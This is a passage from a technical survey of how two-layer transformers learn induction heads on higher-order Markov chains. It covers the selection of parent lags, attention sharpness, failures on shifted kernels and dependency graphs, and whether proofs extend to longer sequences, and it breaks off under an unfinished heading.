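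Training then proceeds in three stages, each of which updates one group of weights and holds the others fixed.

| Stage | Weights updated | Result | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Coefficients c_S | The share of S* approaches 1 exponentially fast | L^(3/2) log L |
| II | Position scores | In the heads for S*, attention to other lags shrinks like 1/t | L^(5/2) |
| III | Sharpness a | a shoots up, then grows like log t until it reaches (log L)/8 | L^(1/4) |

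The times leave out constants and assume that a starts at L^(−3/2). The time for Stage III follows from the growth law in the proof.

In Stage I, the logarithm of c_S*²/c_S² for any other set S grows at a roughly steady rate proportional to Ĩ(S*) − Ĩ(S). This difference is smallest for the set with the second-largest Ĩ(S), so that set falls behind most slowly. In Stage II, the gradient pushes a head toward its lag more strongly the more attention the head already gives that lag. The push is also proportional to the attention still going elsewhere, so it weakens as the head concentrates, and convergence is polynomial instead of exponential.

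In Stage III, a grows at a rate proportional to e^a while it is small and e^(−2a) once it is large. The late rate comes from the derivation in the appendix and fits the paper's description of this stage as logarithmically slow. The theorem as printed instead gives a late rate of 1/a, which would make a grow like the square root of time. Stage III has the slowest growth law but takes the least time, because a is held at its tiny starting value during Stages I and II, which scales down all the gradients in those stages.

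Chen and colleagues checked these patterns in a simulation with parents at lags 1 and 2, M = 3 and L = 100. The coefficient for lags 1 and 2 became dominant, the first two heads concentrated their attention on their respective lags, and a was still rising when training stopped. They chose a prior for which S* is the true parent set, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when the rule leaves out a parent.

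### When does the rule select the true parents?

The rule is easiest to read in a symmetric case, where every run of rₙ tokens is equally likely. A particular combination of tokens at the lags in S then has probability 1/d^|S|, where |S| is the number of lags, and the criterion becomes

Ĩ(S) = I(S) / d^|S|

Two lags score higher than one only if they carry more than d times as much information, which is a demanding requirement for all but the smallest alphabets. Suppose there are ten symbols, and the token at one lag allows a correct guess 40% of the time, with the other nine symbols equally likely the rest of the time. That lag carries information of 1.0 and scores 0.100. The most information that any set of lags can carry is d − 1 = 9, so even a pair that completely determines the next token scores only 0.090, less than the single lag.

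An example with two symbols, 0 and 1, shows what kind of dependence passes the test. Let the next token repeat the one two places back with probability q₀ if the token in between is 0, and with probability q₁ if it is 1. Both lags are parents, and all four pairs of adjacent tokens are equally likely. The token in between carries no information by itself. With u = 2q₀ − 1 and v = 2q₁ − 1, the other two quantities are

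I(lag 2) = ((u + v)/2)²  and  I(lags 1 and 2) = (u² + v²)/2

The pair scores higher than lag 2 only if it carries more than twice as much information, a condition that simplifies to uv < 0. This means the token in between must reverse the effect of the older one, making a repeat likely in one case and unlikely in the other. If it only strengthens or weakens the effect, lag 2 scores higher and training leaves out a true parent.

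The table gives scores for three such kernels with M = 3 and D = 2. It includes lag 3, which is not a parent. In each row, no other set scores higher than the winner.

| q₀ and q₁ | Lag 2 | Lags 1 and 2 | Lag 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.180 | 0.113 | 0.004 | Lag 2 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.065 | Lags 1 and 2 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.328 | Lag 3 |

In the last row, the next token is nearly always 0 if the previous two tokens are the same and 1 if they differ. Without noise, this rule produces sequences like 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, which repeat every three tokens. With the noise, the token three places back still matches the next one 90.5% of the time. The true parents predict the next token 95% of the time, but the penalty for rare matches applies to them twice, once for each token in the pair. If all the training kernels are like this, the theorem's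 conditions hold for long enough sequences, and training converges to a head that matches on a token that isn't a parent. The predictions then stay worse than the best possible even on training-like data, however long the sequence is.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that S* may leave out parents or include informative tokens that aren't parents. They identify two cases in which S* contains exactly the parents.

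One case is n = 1, where each token has a single parent. The parent carries more information than any other lag, and a single lag also has the smallest penalty, so the parent's lag is selected. This recovers the selection result of Nichani and colleagues for ordinary chains.

The other case is when the designer knows n and gives the feed-forward layer only sets of exactly n lags. All the candidate sets then have the same penalty, and by the data processing inequality no set carries more information than the true parents. This argument needs one more condition than the paper states. Chen and colleagues assume that if every run of rₙ tokens is equally likely, so is every run of any other length. But a run of rₙ + 1 tokens contains a token and all its parents, so runs of that length can't all be equally likely unless the parents have no influence.

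For the kernel in the last row of the table, if the window covers six places and only pairs compete, lags 3 and 6 score 0.272 and the true parents score 0.203. The tokens three and six places back usually agree, so both match more than one time in four, and the pair's penalty is smaller. The argument is sound if the window goes back no further than the furthest parent, but the paper assumes a longer window.

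### How sharp is the trained head?

The proof tracks *a* until it reaches (log L)/8. At that point, an exact match on S* gets e^a = L^(1/8) times the attention of a non-match, and the gap between the model and the GIH is at most of order L^(−1/8). Both quantities change very slowly with L.

As in the one-parent case, the output on a long sequence is a blend. The share that goes to the overall frequencies, according to a formula in the proof, is

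w = 1 / (1 + μ(z)(e^a − 1))

where μ(z) is the probability of the current context. The table evaluates this for two lags when all contexts are equally likely.

| L | Attention to a match, relative to a non-match | L^(−1/8) | w with 2 symbols | w with 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 10⁸ | 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

At L = 100, the length used in the simulation, the model at the proof's endpoint would hardly be an induction head. At 10⁸ tokens the rate falls to 0.1, but with ten symbols, overall frequencies still make up 92% of the output. The two columns are compatible because the rate omits a constant proportional to 1/μ(z), which is at least 100 for two lags and ten symbols.

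These lengths are also far below those the theorem covers. For two symbols, a window of three, two parents that are both selected, and γ = 0.1, the conditions in the appendix require L of roughly 10⁴⁰, even with every unspecified constant set to 1. At that length e^a would be 100,000 and the head would be sharp. The theorem therefore describes a working circuit in the limit, but it gives no information about the sharpness of a model trained on a few hundred tokens. Like the limit on β in the one-parent proof, (log L)/8 only marks where the error estimates stop working.

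Finite sharpness isn't necessarily a defect, either. D'Angelo and colleagues study a two-layer circuit in which every matching lag adds β to a position's score, so partial matches also count. With two lags, a position that matches on one gets e^β times the weight of a position that matches on neither, and a full match gets e^(2β) times that weight. When full matches are rare, the estimate relies more on partial ones, as older statistical language models fell back on shorter contexts.

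They derive an approximate formula for the β that best imitates adding a constant to every count. With five symbols, two parents and 100 tokens, adding 1 to each count corresponds to a β of about 2.4, so a full match outweighs a complete mismatch by about 115 to 1. With 1,000 tokens, β is about 4.4. Even this deliberately softened head is far sharper than the one at the end of Chen and colleagues' proof, where the ratio is 1.8 to 1.

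Chen and colleagues' model can no longer use partial matches by the end of Stage I. Once S* has nearly all the share, a position that matches on only one of two selected lags scores the same as one that matches on neither. Trained transformers seem to use partial matches when they are helpful. D'Angelo and colleagues trained models on kernels in which contexts with the same most recent token had similar next-token probabilities. A standard two-layer transformer spread its attention over full and partial matches and predicted better than any method that adds a fixed constant to the counts. In the models whose weights they could read directly, a match on the most recent token had more weight than a match on the older one. D'Angelo and colleagues present these experiments alongside a hand-built construction, but they don't prove that training reaches the construction or determine which values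 of β minimize the population loss.

### How far is this from a guarantee for new kernels?

Chen and colleagues come closest to a statement about predictions in an appendix lemma. For any kernel in the support of the prior, with probability at least 1 − O(1/L) over the sequence, the trained model's output differs from the GIH's by at most order L^(−1/8), summed over all symbols. The lemma does not bound how far the GIH is from the true kernel.

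Turning this into an out-of-distribution guarantee would take two more steps. The easier one is to extend the lemma to kernels that the prior never produces. The lemma's proof uses only the lower bound γ on the kernel's entries and the rate at which the chain forgets its past, and the trained weights don't depend on the test kernel. The proof should therefore also cover any new kernel that meets those two bounds, although Chen and colleagues don't state this.

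The other step is to show that the GIH is accurate, and here the case of several parents differs from the case of one. If S* is the true parent set, the counts converge to the transition probabilities, and the result would resemble the second theorem of Nichani and colleagues. If S* leaves out a parent, the counts converge to the transition probabilities averaged over the missing parent's values, and a longer context doesn't remove the error. A guarantee for new kernels would need to assume that the selection rule finds the parents under the training prior, in addition to the conditions on the test kernel.

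### What the architecture allows and where training can stall

Results on representation suggest that the architecture does not cause this difficulty. The two-layer construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* matches on the last k tokens with one head in each layer. Previous constructions needed either k heads in the first layer or a third layer.

An intermediate version can handle a context of any length with only two heads in the first layer. One head combines the last k tokens into a single vector, a weighted average with weights proportional to 1, 3, 9 and so on, the largest going to the oldest token. For k = 2, the context "A then B" becomes 0.75 A + 0.25 B, and "B then A" becomes 0.25 A + 0.75 B, so the vector preserves the order. The other head does the same for the k tokens before each position. The second layer compares the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which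 is 1 for an exact match and smaller otherwise.

But the difference can be tiny. With k = 5 and five different symbols in the context, replacing only the most recent token with a new symbol lowers the cosine from 1 to 1 − 1/7,381. The second layer needs a sharpness in the thousands to tell those two contexts apart. Such weights exist, but there is no proof that training produces them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* analyses training only for first-order chains, on the simplified model from the previous section.

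Training may also stall before the model learns to match on as many tokens as it needs. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied the population loss of a two-layer model on higher-order chains. They constructed weights that make the model match on fewer tokens than the data require, and proved that the gradient at those weights approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger.

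To see why, suppose that each token depends on the previous two, but the model matches on only the previous one, with very sharp attention. A small change to the parameters barely affects the positions that get almost no attention, because the softmax changes each attention weight roughly in proportion to its current size. The positions that do get attention all come right after the same symbol. In the construction of Varre and colleagues, any small change in the prediction then depends only on that symbol, and with a long sequence the model already makes the best prediction that the symbol allows. So no small change to the parameters improves the prediction to first order, even though a head that also copied the token two places back would do much better.

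The bound on the gradient has two parts. The first is proportional to the squared error of the lower-order counts, which falls as the sequence grows. The second is proportional to T√c·e^(−c), where T is the sequence length and c is the scale of the weights.

Training slows near a point with almost no gradient, but it doesn't necessarily stop there. Varre and colleagues trained a model with two copying heads on sequences of 32 tokens over five symbols, where each token depended on the previous two. At first both heads spread their attention evenly. Then both copied the previous token, and the loss stayed flat for a long time at about the level of a head that matches on one token. Eventually one head switched to copying the token two places back, and the loss dropped again. The theorem describes the shape of the loss, but doesn't predict how long such a plateau lasts or whether training always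 leaves it.

The training process in Chen and colleagues' theorem has no such plateaus. Varre and colleagues attribute this to the three-stage training and to the starting condition, which assigns each head its own lag and so prevents two heads from copying the same token. The convergence proof therefore assumes that the heads attend to different positions, which was the part of the process that took longest in Varre and colleagues' experiment.

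Work from 2026 does not appear to have closed this gap. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still cites Chen and colleagues for extending Nichani and colleagues' analysis to higher-order chains. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyses how several softmax heads learn when some past positions matter more than others, and argues that freezing blocks of weights to impose stages would hide part of what happens. Because its setting is positional, it is more relevant to how heads learn to copy different lags than to the matching step that estimates a new kernel.

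## What happens when the test data depend on different earlier positions?

In the models that the convergence theorems cover, a trained induction head can't change which earlier positions it copies. The first-layer scores in Nichani and colleagues' reduced model depend only on positions, so after training every input gets the same copying pattern. Chen and colleagues' copying heads work the same way, and the coefficients that determine which lags to match on are also fixed after training.

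The full disentangled transformer could make copying depend on the tokens, but the weights that would do this stayed small during training. When Nichani and colleagues trained models on graphs with two or three parents per token, each first-layer head learned to attend to one parent for each position, again in a fixed pattern.

So the weights encode the dependency graph, and the guarantee for unseen kernels covers new transition probabilities only when each token depends on the same earlier positions as in training. A model trained on sequences where each token depends on the one two places back would also get a guarantee, but only for sequences with that dependency.

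Two examples show what can go wrong outside that condition. Both assume long sequences and sharp attention, and both are short calculations from the counting rule rather than published results.

### A lag-1 head on lag-2 data

Suppose training produced a head that copies the immediately preceding token. The test sequence has two symbols, A and B, and each token repeats the one two places back with probability 0.9. The odd and even positions then form separate chains, so a head that counts adjacent pairs ends up predicting the overall frequencies, which are 50/50. The correct prediction is 90/10 in favor of the symbol two places back.

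For a general kernel π̃ with long-run frequencies μ̃, the head's average loss exceeds the best possible loss by

Σ μ̃(s) π̃(s′ | s) log( π̃(s′ | s) / μ̃(s′) )

summed over all pairs of symbols. This is the ordinary mutual information between a token and its parent. In the example it is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The sequence length doesn't appear in the formula. A head that copied the correct lag would have about 5,000 matches to count in 10,000 tokens, and a standard error of about 0.004. The lag-1 head is off by 0.4 at that length and at any greater one.

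Making the attention softer or sharper doesn't help, because matching and non-matching positions have the same token frequencies.

Other changes to the graph hurt performance less. The table uses the task of Nichani and colleagues, in which the target always depends on the last token. It also uses the same kernel, which repeats the parent with probability 0.9. In the "pairs" graph, each even position depends on the odd position just before it, and the odd positions have no parent.

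| Training graph | Test graph | Predicted chance of a repeat | True chance | Lasting excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | Lag 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.368 |
| Lag 1 | Pairs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Lag 2 | Lag 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| Pairs | Lag 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A lag-1 head tested on pairs counts every adjacent pair, but only half of them are a parent and its child, so its estimate of the repeat probability is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. A lag-2 head tested on an ordinary chain measures the chance of a repeat after two steps, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The model trained on pairs still estimates the repeat probability correctly on a chain, but from half the data, because it counts only the pairs that end at even positions, and in a chain all of those are a parent and its child.

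The same-graph condition in the theorem is therefore stricter than the circuit needs. The circuit only needs every pair it counts to be a parent and its child in the test data. Extra dependencies it doesn't count are harmless in this task.

There is a measured parallel, although the shift is in the tokens' labels and not in their positions. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sequences in which each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of coordinates, U and V, and each coordinate followed its own Markov chain. At test time they scrambled the 64 labels, so that the coordinates, as the model had learned to read them, no longer moved independently. The best predictor that still assumes two independent chains should end up with an excess loss of

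H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where H is entropy and the primes mark the next token's coordinates. Like the mutual information above, this is the information that the learned structure can't use.

For one group of sources, the formula gave an excess loss of 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits, and that of an exact Bayesian predictor with the same false assumption was 2.299 bits, so nearly all of the transformer's excess came from the assumption. For a second group, with less predictable transitions, the formula gave 0.966 bits and the transformer's excess loss was 1.040 bits.

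### A head that ignores one of the parents

A head can also fail when the test data have the same parents as the training data. Suppose every token depends on the previous two. In training, the next token repeats the previous one with probability 0.8 if the previous two tokens agree, and 0.7 if they differ. Chen and colleagues' model selects lags by a score, which is 0.154 for lag 1 alone and 0.113 for the two lags together. No other set of one or two lags in a three-token window scores higher than lag 1, so the trained head matches on the previous token only.

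The head predicts a repeat with probability 0.78 in both situations, which raises its loss on the training distribution by only about 0.005 nats per token.

Now suppose the test kernel is a noisy XOR. With probability 0.9, the next token is 0 if the previous two are the same and 1 if they differ. With probability 0.1, it is the opposite. Each token still depends on the previous two, and no transition probability is below 0.1, so a floor on the probabilities doesn't exclude this kernel. But the previous token alone carries no information about the next one, so the head's counts converge to 50/50. The head loses 0.368 nats per token at any length, about 77 times its loss from the missing parent in training.

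Training on the XOR kernel itself doesn't necessarily fix the problem. With the same three-token window, the selection rule selects lag 3, which isn't a parent, as it did for the less noisy XOR in the previous section. The trained head would still lose about 0.15 nats per token.

A head that matches on more lags than its training data require would be safer. For example, when the partial-matching circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues matches on lags 1 and 2 with β = 3, the same weights give the more likely symbol a probability of 0.86 on the lag-2 data above and 0.83 on the noisy XOR. The true probability is 0.90 in both cases. However, matching on more lags makes full matches rarer, and Chen and colleagues' selection rule penalizes rare matches, so their training process disfavors the extra lags.

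### When does training keep only the causes?

The XOR example depends on training having dropped a real but weak cause. Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, study a more favourable case where gradient descent keeps the causes and filters out misleading cues. They analyse a simplified transformer on data from a minimal causal chain. The misleading cues are descendants of the target, so they correlate with it because the target influences them.

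Zhang and colleagues' result requires the causal features to be strongly correlated, a requirement they formalize as a "dominant-coordinate condition". When it holds, the weights aligned with the dominant causal direction grow rapidly while the others stay small. Attention scores then become higher for the causes than for the descendants, and the trained predictor relies almost entirely on the causes. They prove guarantees for both the training trajectory and generalization, and report the same process in experiments on vision and language tasks.

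A model like this should still work if the descendants behave differently in the test data, as long as the causes act as they did in training. That wouldn't help either of the heads above. The lag-1 head had learned the true cause, but the test data moved that cause to another position. The XOR head had lost a cause that barely mattered in training. The setting also differs from next-token prediction, where the input contains only earlier tokens and so never includes a descendant of the target. The misleading cues there are tokens like the one at lag 3, which are informative only because they influenced the parents.

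### Inferring the pattern from the sequence

A model could instead infer the dependency pattern from each sequence. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, train transformers on a task that requires this. Each sequence has its own lag, drawn from a small set such as {1, 2, 3}, and every token depends on the token that many places back. The kernel, P*, is the same for all sequences, so the weights can store it, but the model has to infer the lag. This is the reverse of the setting that Nichani and colleagues study.

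The best predictor computes the probability of each lag given the sequence so far, and averages the lags' predictions weighted by those probabilities. It can identify the lag from very little data. With lags 1 and 2 and the kernel that repeats with probability 0.9, each new token of a lag-2 sequence typically multiplies the odds in favour of lag 2 by about 2.4, so the odds reach several thousand to one after ten tokens.

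**What they construct.** D'Angelo and colleagues give explicit weights for a three-layer transformer that approximates this predictor:

1. The first layer scores every candidate lag k at every position i, in proportion to P*(xᵢ | xᵢ₋ₖ), with the scores at each position adding up to 1.
2. The second layer averages these scores over the past. It has one head per lag, and the heads read different positions so that scores for different lags don't get mixed together.
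3. The third layer attends to the token that each lag would make the parent of the next one, with weight proportional to exp(β × average score). The output matrix then applies P*.

When β is large, the third layer copies only from the position given by the lag with the highest average. D'Angelo and colleagues call this a selective induction head. Unlike the heads in the convergence theorems, it doesn't search for earlier occurrences of the current context. The kernel is already in its weights, so it doesn't need examples of what followed a symbol.

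In the example with lags 1 and 2, each lag scores 0.5 at positions where the two candidate parents are the same symbol. Where they differ, the lag whose candidate matches the current token scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.1. Over a long lag-2 sequence, the scores average 0.66 for lag 2 and 0.34 for lag 1, so the circuit correctly selects lag 2.

The selection works on long sequences if the true lag has the highest expected score. D'Angelo and colleagues claim this holds in general but prove it only when there are two candidate lags or when the tokens at the candidate lags are independent. They also prove a version without the normalization that attention imposes, and they rely on numerical checks for other cases. The printed proof for independent lags has a sign error near the end, but correcting it gives the intended result. The claim also allows ties, which would leave the circuit unable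 to choose.

They trained three-layer transformers on sequences of 128 tokens over five symbols. With enough heads, both disentangled and standard models matched the construction, which matched the maximum-likelihood choice of lag. The attention patterns in the first and third layers were nearly identical to the constructed ones, while the second layer averaged somewhat differently. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tested, up to three per layer, but this doesn't prove that every two-layer model must fail. There is also no theorem that gradient descent reaches the three-layer circuit.

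The trained model can select only lags that appeared in training. In the construction, the first and third layers exclude all other lags, so a model trained on lags 1, 2 and 3 cannot select lag 4.

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary the whole graph between prompts, drawing each position's parent at random from the positions before it. Each prompt contains several example sequences that share this graph, followed by a new sequence to predict. The kernel π is again fixed throughout training.

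The construction needs only two layers because the examples line up position by position. Each first-layer head copies the tokens from one example. To score position j as the possible parent of position i, the second layer sums log π(token at i | token at j) over the examples. A softmax over these sums gives the exact probability of each possible parent.

Wei and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, this constructed model puts all its attention on the true parent. The proof requires lower bounds on the transition probabilities and on how often each symbol appears at each position, as well as some dependence between the token and its parent. In experiments, trained models came close to the ideal predictor, and the learned matrix was close to log π up to a shift that doesn't affect the attention.

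They also prove that, at the start of training, raising the attention score of the true parent improves the prediction at least as much as raising the score of any other position. But the model can't raise each score separately, because all the scores come from a single matrix that compares symbols. The theorem doesn't cover how that matrix changes as training continues, so it is much weaker than the convergence theorems for fixed graphs.

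Both papers let the pattern vary by fixing the kernel, so a new kernel can also make the model select the wrong pattern. Suppose a selective head has learned the kernel that repeats with probability 0.9, and the test sequence has lag 2 but switches symbols with probability 0.9. This reverses the ranking of the average scores from before, so the head selects lag 1. It then assigns probability 0.9 to the last token repeating, which happens only half the time. Calculated as in the first two examples, the excess loss is 0.88 nats per token, more than twice that of guessing 50/50. An ordinary induction head with lag 2 in its weights would handle this sequence without difficulty.

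One way to handle an unknown lag and an unknown kernel together is to find earlier occurrences of the whole window of recent tokens and count which tokens followed them. D'Angelo and colleagues point out that this method ignores the simple structure of their task and needs on the order of S^(k+1) tokens, where S is the number of symbols and k is the longest lag. With five symbols and lags up to 3, that is on the order of 625 tokens, although the kernel has only 25 entries.

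## Do the proofs cover sequences longer than those in training?

Neither Nichani and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues prove anything about sequences longer than those in training. Nichani and colleagues analyse a model that has no weights for the extra positions. Chen and colleagues analyse one that can run at any length, but in their proof the sharpness of its attention depends on the training length.

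The attention shares below are illustrative calculations from the softmax formula, not published results. Most assume a sequence long enough for token frequencies to have stabilized.

### A table with no row for position T + 1

On a Markov chain, training raises one entry in each row of Nichani and colleagues' table of position scores, the entry for the previous position. Each row has its own weights, so the entry that makes position 57 copy from position 56 is separate from the one that makes position 58 copy from position 57. These entries don't form a general rule that would also cover position T + 1.

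Making the table larger before training doesn't help with longer sequences. Training sequences of length T never use the extra rows, so those rows stay at their initial value of zero. A row of zeros spreads attention evenly, so a position beyond T holds an average of all the tokens so far instead of a copy of its parent.

Suppose the final token makes up a tenth of the sequence and β = 5. Up to position T, a match gets a weight of e⁵, about 148, and a non-match gets 1. Each position after T holds an average that is one-tenth final token, so it scores 0.5 and gets a weight of e^0.5, about 1.65, whatever token came before it. The last column of the table gives the model's probability for a symbol that follows the final token half the time and has an overall frequency of 0.10.

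| Sequence length | Share of attention on correct matches | Predicted probability (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 2T | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 10T | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 100T | 0.08 | 0.13 |

In a sequence ten times the training length T, nine-tenths of the evidence about the kernel lies beyond position T. The model doesn't distinguish which of those positions follow an earlier occurrence of the final token, so it includes all of them in its average, and a longer sequence makes the prediction worse.

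A designer who knew the pattern could write it into the new rows by hand, and the circuit would then work, but the pattern in those rows would come from the designer's knowledge rather than from training. Row T would need the same repair, because the last token of each training sequence is drawn independently of everything before it, so that row never learns a parent. Shorter sequences are easier, since the rows they need already exist and the head has fewer matches to count.

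### What relative positions repair, and what they leave

Chen and colleagues score distances instead of positions, so a head that has learned to copy from one place back can do this at position 50 or position 50,000. The second layer doesn't use the sequence length either, so the model can process a sequence of any length.

They also argue that the generalized induction head (GIH), the estimator their model approaches, applies to sequences of any length and doesn't depend on the prior, so they expect the trained model to generalize to other lengths and priors. Both properties hold for the GIH once its lags are fixed. But the trained model differs from the GIH because its attention has a finite sharpness, a.

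If a fraction p of the earlier positions match, their share of the attention is

p·e^a / (p·e^a + 1 − p)

Sequence length doesn't appear in this formula, so with p = 0.1 and a = 5, matches get 94% of the attention at any length, which is much better than the table of absolute positions. But for the same reason, a longer sequence can't correct for attention that is too soft. In the example with a true probability of 0.50, the prediction settles at about 0.475, an error of 0.025 that more context doesn't remove. The random error from having few matches to count is about 0.16 at 100 tokens, 0.05 at 1,000 and 0.016 at 10,000. Up to roughly 4,000 tokens, the random error is larger and more context helps a lot. Beyond that, most of the error is the constant 0.025 set in training.

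The proof by Chen and colleagues ends at a = (log L)/8, where L is the training length. At that point, a model trained on 100-token sequences gives these matches about 16% of the attention, and it would still give them 16% in a test sequence of a million tokens. Training on million-token sequences would raise the endpoint to 1.7 and the share to 38%. Real training can raise a well past these endpoints, but a longer test sequence doesn't raise it once training has stopped.

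A weak guarantee for longer sequences seems provable. The L^(−1/8) bound limits the gap between the trained model and the GIH, and the argument for extending it to new kernels should also work for longer test sequences. L would still be the training length, so the bound would not improve as the test sequence grew. Chen and colleagues don't state this result.

**Contexts that don't recur.** The formula assumes that matches keep turning up at the same rate. If the current context has occurred only once among L earlier tokens, the share of attention on that one match is

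e^a / (e^a + L − 1)

For a = 5, the match's share of attention falls from 0.60 at L = 100 to 0.13 at L = 1,000 and 0.01 at L = 10,000. Each non-match gets little attention, but their number grows with length. To hold the share at 0.60, a would have to rise by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. This case does not arise in the convergence theorems because their floor on transition probabilities makes every context recur at a steady rate. It does arise in tasks like copying a name that appeared only once, a long way back.

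In D'Angelo and colleagues' formula, the best sharpness also increases with sequence length, so a head tuned to short sequences would not be sharp enough for long ones.

Training selects the GIH's lags once, so the predictions still depend on the training prior, and the GIH can't switch to lags that a longer test sequence would justify.

Suppose there are ten equally common symbols, and matching on a second lag would eventually lower the loss by 0.05 nats per token. By the usual large-sample approximation, estimating the probabilities from a sequence of L tokens adds about 45/L nats per token to the loss for a head that matches on one lag, and 450/L for a head that matches on two. The one-lag head is better up to about 8,100 tokens, after which the two-lag head is better. A model that has learned to match on one lag will still run on 100,000 tokens, but it will miss the 0.05-nat reduction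 from the second lag. So the GIH is not a good estimator at every length to which it can be applied.

### The length experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their expectation on the model from their staged simulation. They had trained it on 100-token sequences over three symbols, drawing each row of the kernel from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01. They measured its cross-entropy loss at eight lengths from 10 to 1,000 tokens, using test kernels drawn with α = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and the same parents as in training.

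The loss tended to fall as the sequences got longer, for all three values of α. At α = 0.2 it rose slightly just past the training length of 100, then fell again. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes to longer sequences and is robust to a change of prior.

The change of prior was substantial. At α = 0.01, two tokens drawn from the same row of the kernel agree 98% of the time, so seeing a context once is nearly enough to know what follows it. At α = 0.2, they agree only 75% of the time, so a good prediction has to combine several observations. The model kept improving with more context on the α = 0.2 data, which is evidence that it counts matches and doesn't just copy the latest one.

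However, a falling loss is weak evidence that the model is close to optimal. The fixed-sharpness model in the example above would also have a falling loss, since its random error shrinks while its lasting error stays. Even a model that only predicted overall frequencies would improve for a while, as it estimated those frequencies better. The gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss at each length would show whether the model is close to optimal, as would a comparison with a model trained at 1,000 tokens. The heights of the three curves also can't be compared directly, because the best possible loss differs between them. The average entropy of a kernel row is about 0.14 nats at α = 0.05 and 0.42 nats at α = 0.2.

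All three test priors differ from the training prior, so the experiment never changes length alone, which makes the rise at α = 0.2 hard to interpret. On average, extra tokens should only improve the GIH's counts, so the rise came either from chance in the test sequences or from a difference between the trained model and the GIH. Chen and colleagues don't explain it.

### Theorems that do address length

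Most theorems about longer inputs leave out gradient training. They assume that a learner fits the short inputs, and the question is how long those inputs must be for it to fit longer ones too. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) answer this for transformers with one or two layers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, and Chen, Ma and Li (2025) answer it for automata and some simple counting programs in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that in general no such length can be computed. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) also account for the number of training examples in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*.

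*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) and *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) both include gradient training in their analyses.

| Result | Learner | Task | Gradient training analysed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izzo and colleagues | Any model that nearly fits all inputs up to some length | Whatever the model class can compute, including a generalized induction head | No |
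| Chen, Ma and Li | The simplest program that fits all inputs up to some length | Accepting or rejecting binary strings | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Any learner that sees all inputs up to some length | Accepting or rejecting strings | No |
| Henry and colleagues | Any model, or a randomly chosen one, that fits a random sample | Functions that fixed-precision transformers compute | No |
| Huang, Wang and Lee | Gradient flow | Linear regression from examples in the prompt | Yes |
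| Huang, Wen and colleagues | Gradient descent in two stages | Following a value through a chain of operations | Yes |

None of the six papers proves that a gradient-trained induction head works on longer sequences. Izzo and colleagues study the most similar task, and Huang, Wen and colleagues use the most similar method.

### How long do the training inputs have to be?

The proof by Izzo and colleagues works by simulation. Let f be the target and g the learned model, both from the same class of transformers, and suppose they agree to within ε on every input of up to N tokens. Given a much longer input x, the proof constructs an input z of at most N tokens on which f and g each give almost the same output as on x. Since f and g agree to within ε on z, they nearly agree on x. For two-layer models, z consists of contiguous blocks sampled from x, which preserve local patterns, such as which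 token follows which, and together preserve the running frequencies of the tokens.

Izzo and colleagues' models attend to the whole preceding sequence, so if the previous token got a fixed bonus, its share of the attention would shrink as the sequence grew. To prevent this, they multiply the positional scores by the logarithm of the position. At position i, a nearby token with a positional score of φ then gets a weight of about iᶲ, while all the other tokens together get a weight of order i. If φ is above 1, the nearby token outweighs the rest at every length, and the first layer can keep copying it.

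For two layers, an N of order (C/ε)^m is sufficient. C measures the complexity of the two models and grows exponentially with the size of their attention weights. The exponent m is at least 3, and is larger if the best positional score is only slightly ahead of the next. For a head that matches on the last k tokens, a heuristic calculation by Izzo and colleagues gives a training length of ε^(−Θ(k²)), where Θ(k²) means a quantity proportional to k². If the constant of proportionality were 1, an error of ε = 0.1 would require a training length of 10 tokens for k = 1, 10,000 for k = 2 and a billion for k = 3.

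This estimate can hold only if the context recurs often enough. In the two-layer models, the second layer's matching scores can't exceed a fixed limit, so the attention on a lone match goes to zero as the sequence grows, as in the calculation above. Changing the token after that match would then change the correct answer but hardly affect the output.

Izzo and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on this task and tested them on longer sequences. For a fixed training length, the test loss levelled off as the test sequences grew, so the models kept working on longer inputs but their accuracy didn't keep improving. The loss levelled off at a lower value for models trained on longer sequences, and at a higher value for larger alphabets and larger k. Attention of fixed sharpness would produce the same pattern, because it leaves an error that doesn't depend on the test length and is larger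 when matches are rarer, as they are with more symbols or longer contexts. The losses alone don't establish that this was the cause.

These bounds assume that g fits every input up to length N. Izzo and colleagues also give a version for average error, but only for one-layer models and tokens drawn independently. They suggest that it could be extended to Markov chains. They also show that some condition on the data is necessary, because no training length would be enough if short sequences used one set of symbols and long sequences used another.

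### When no bound can be computed

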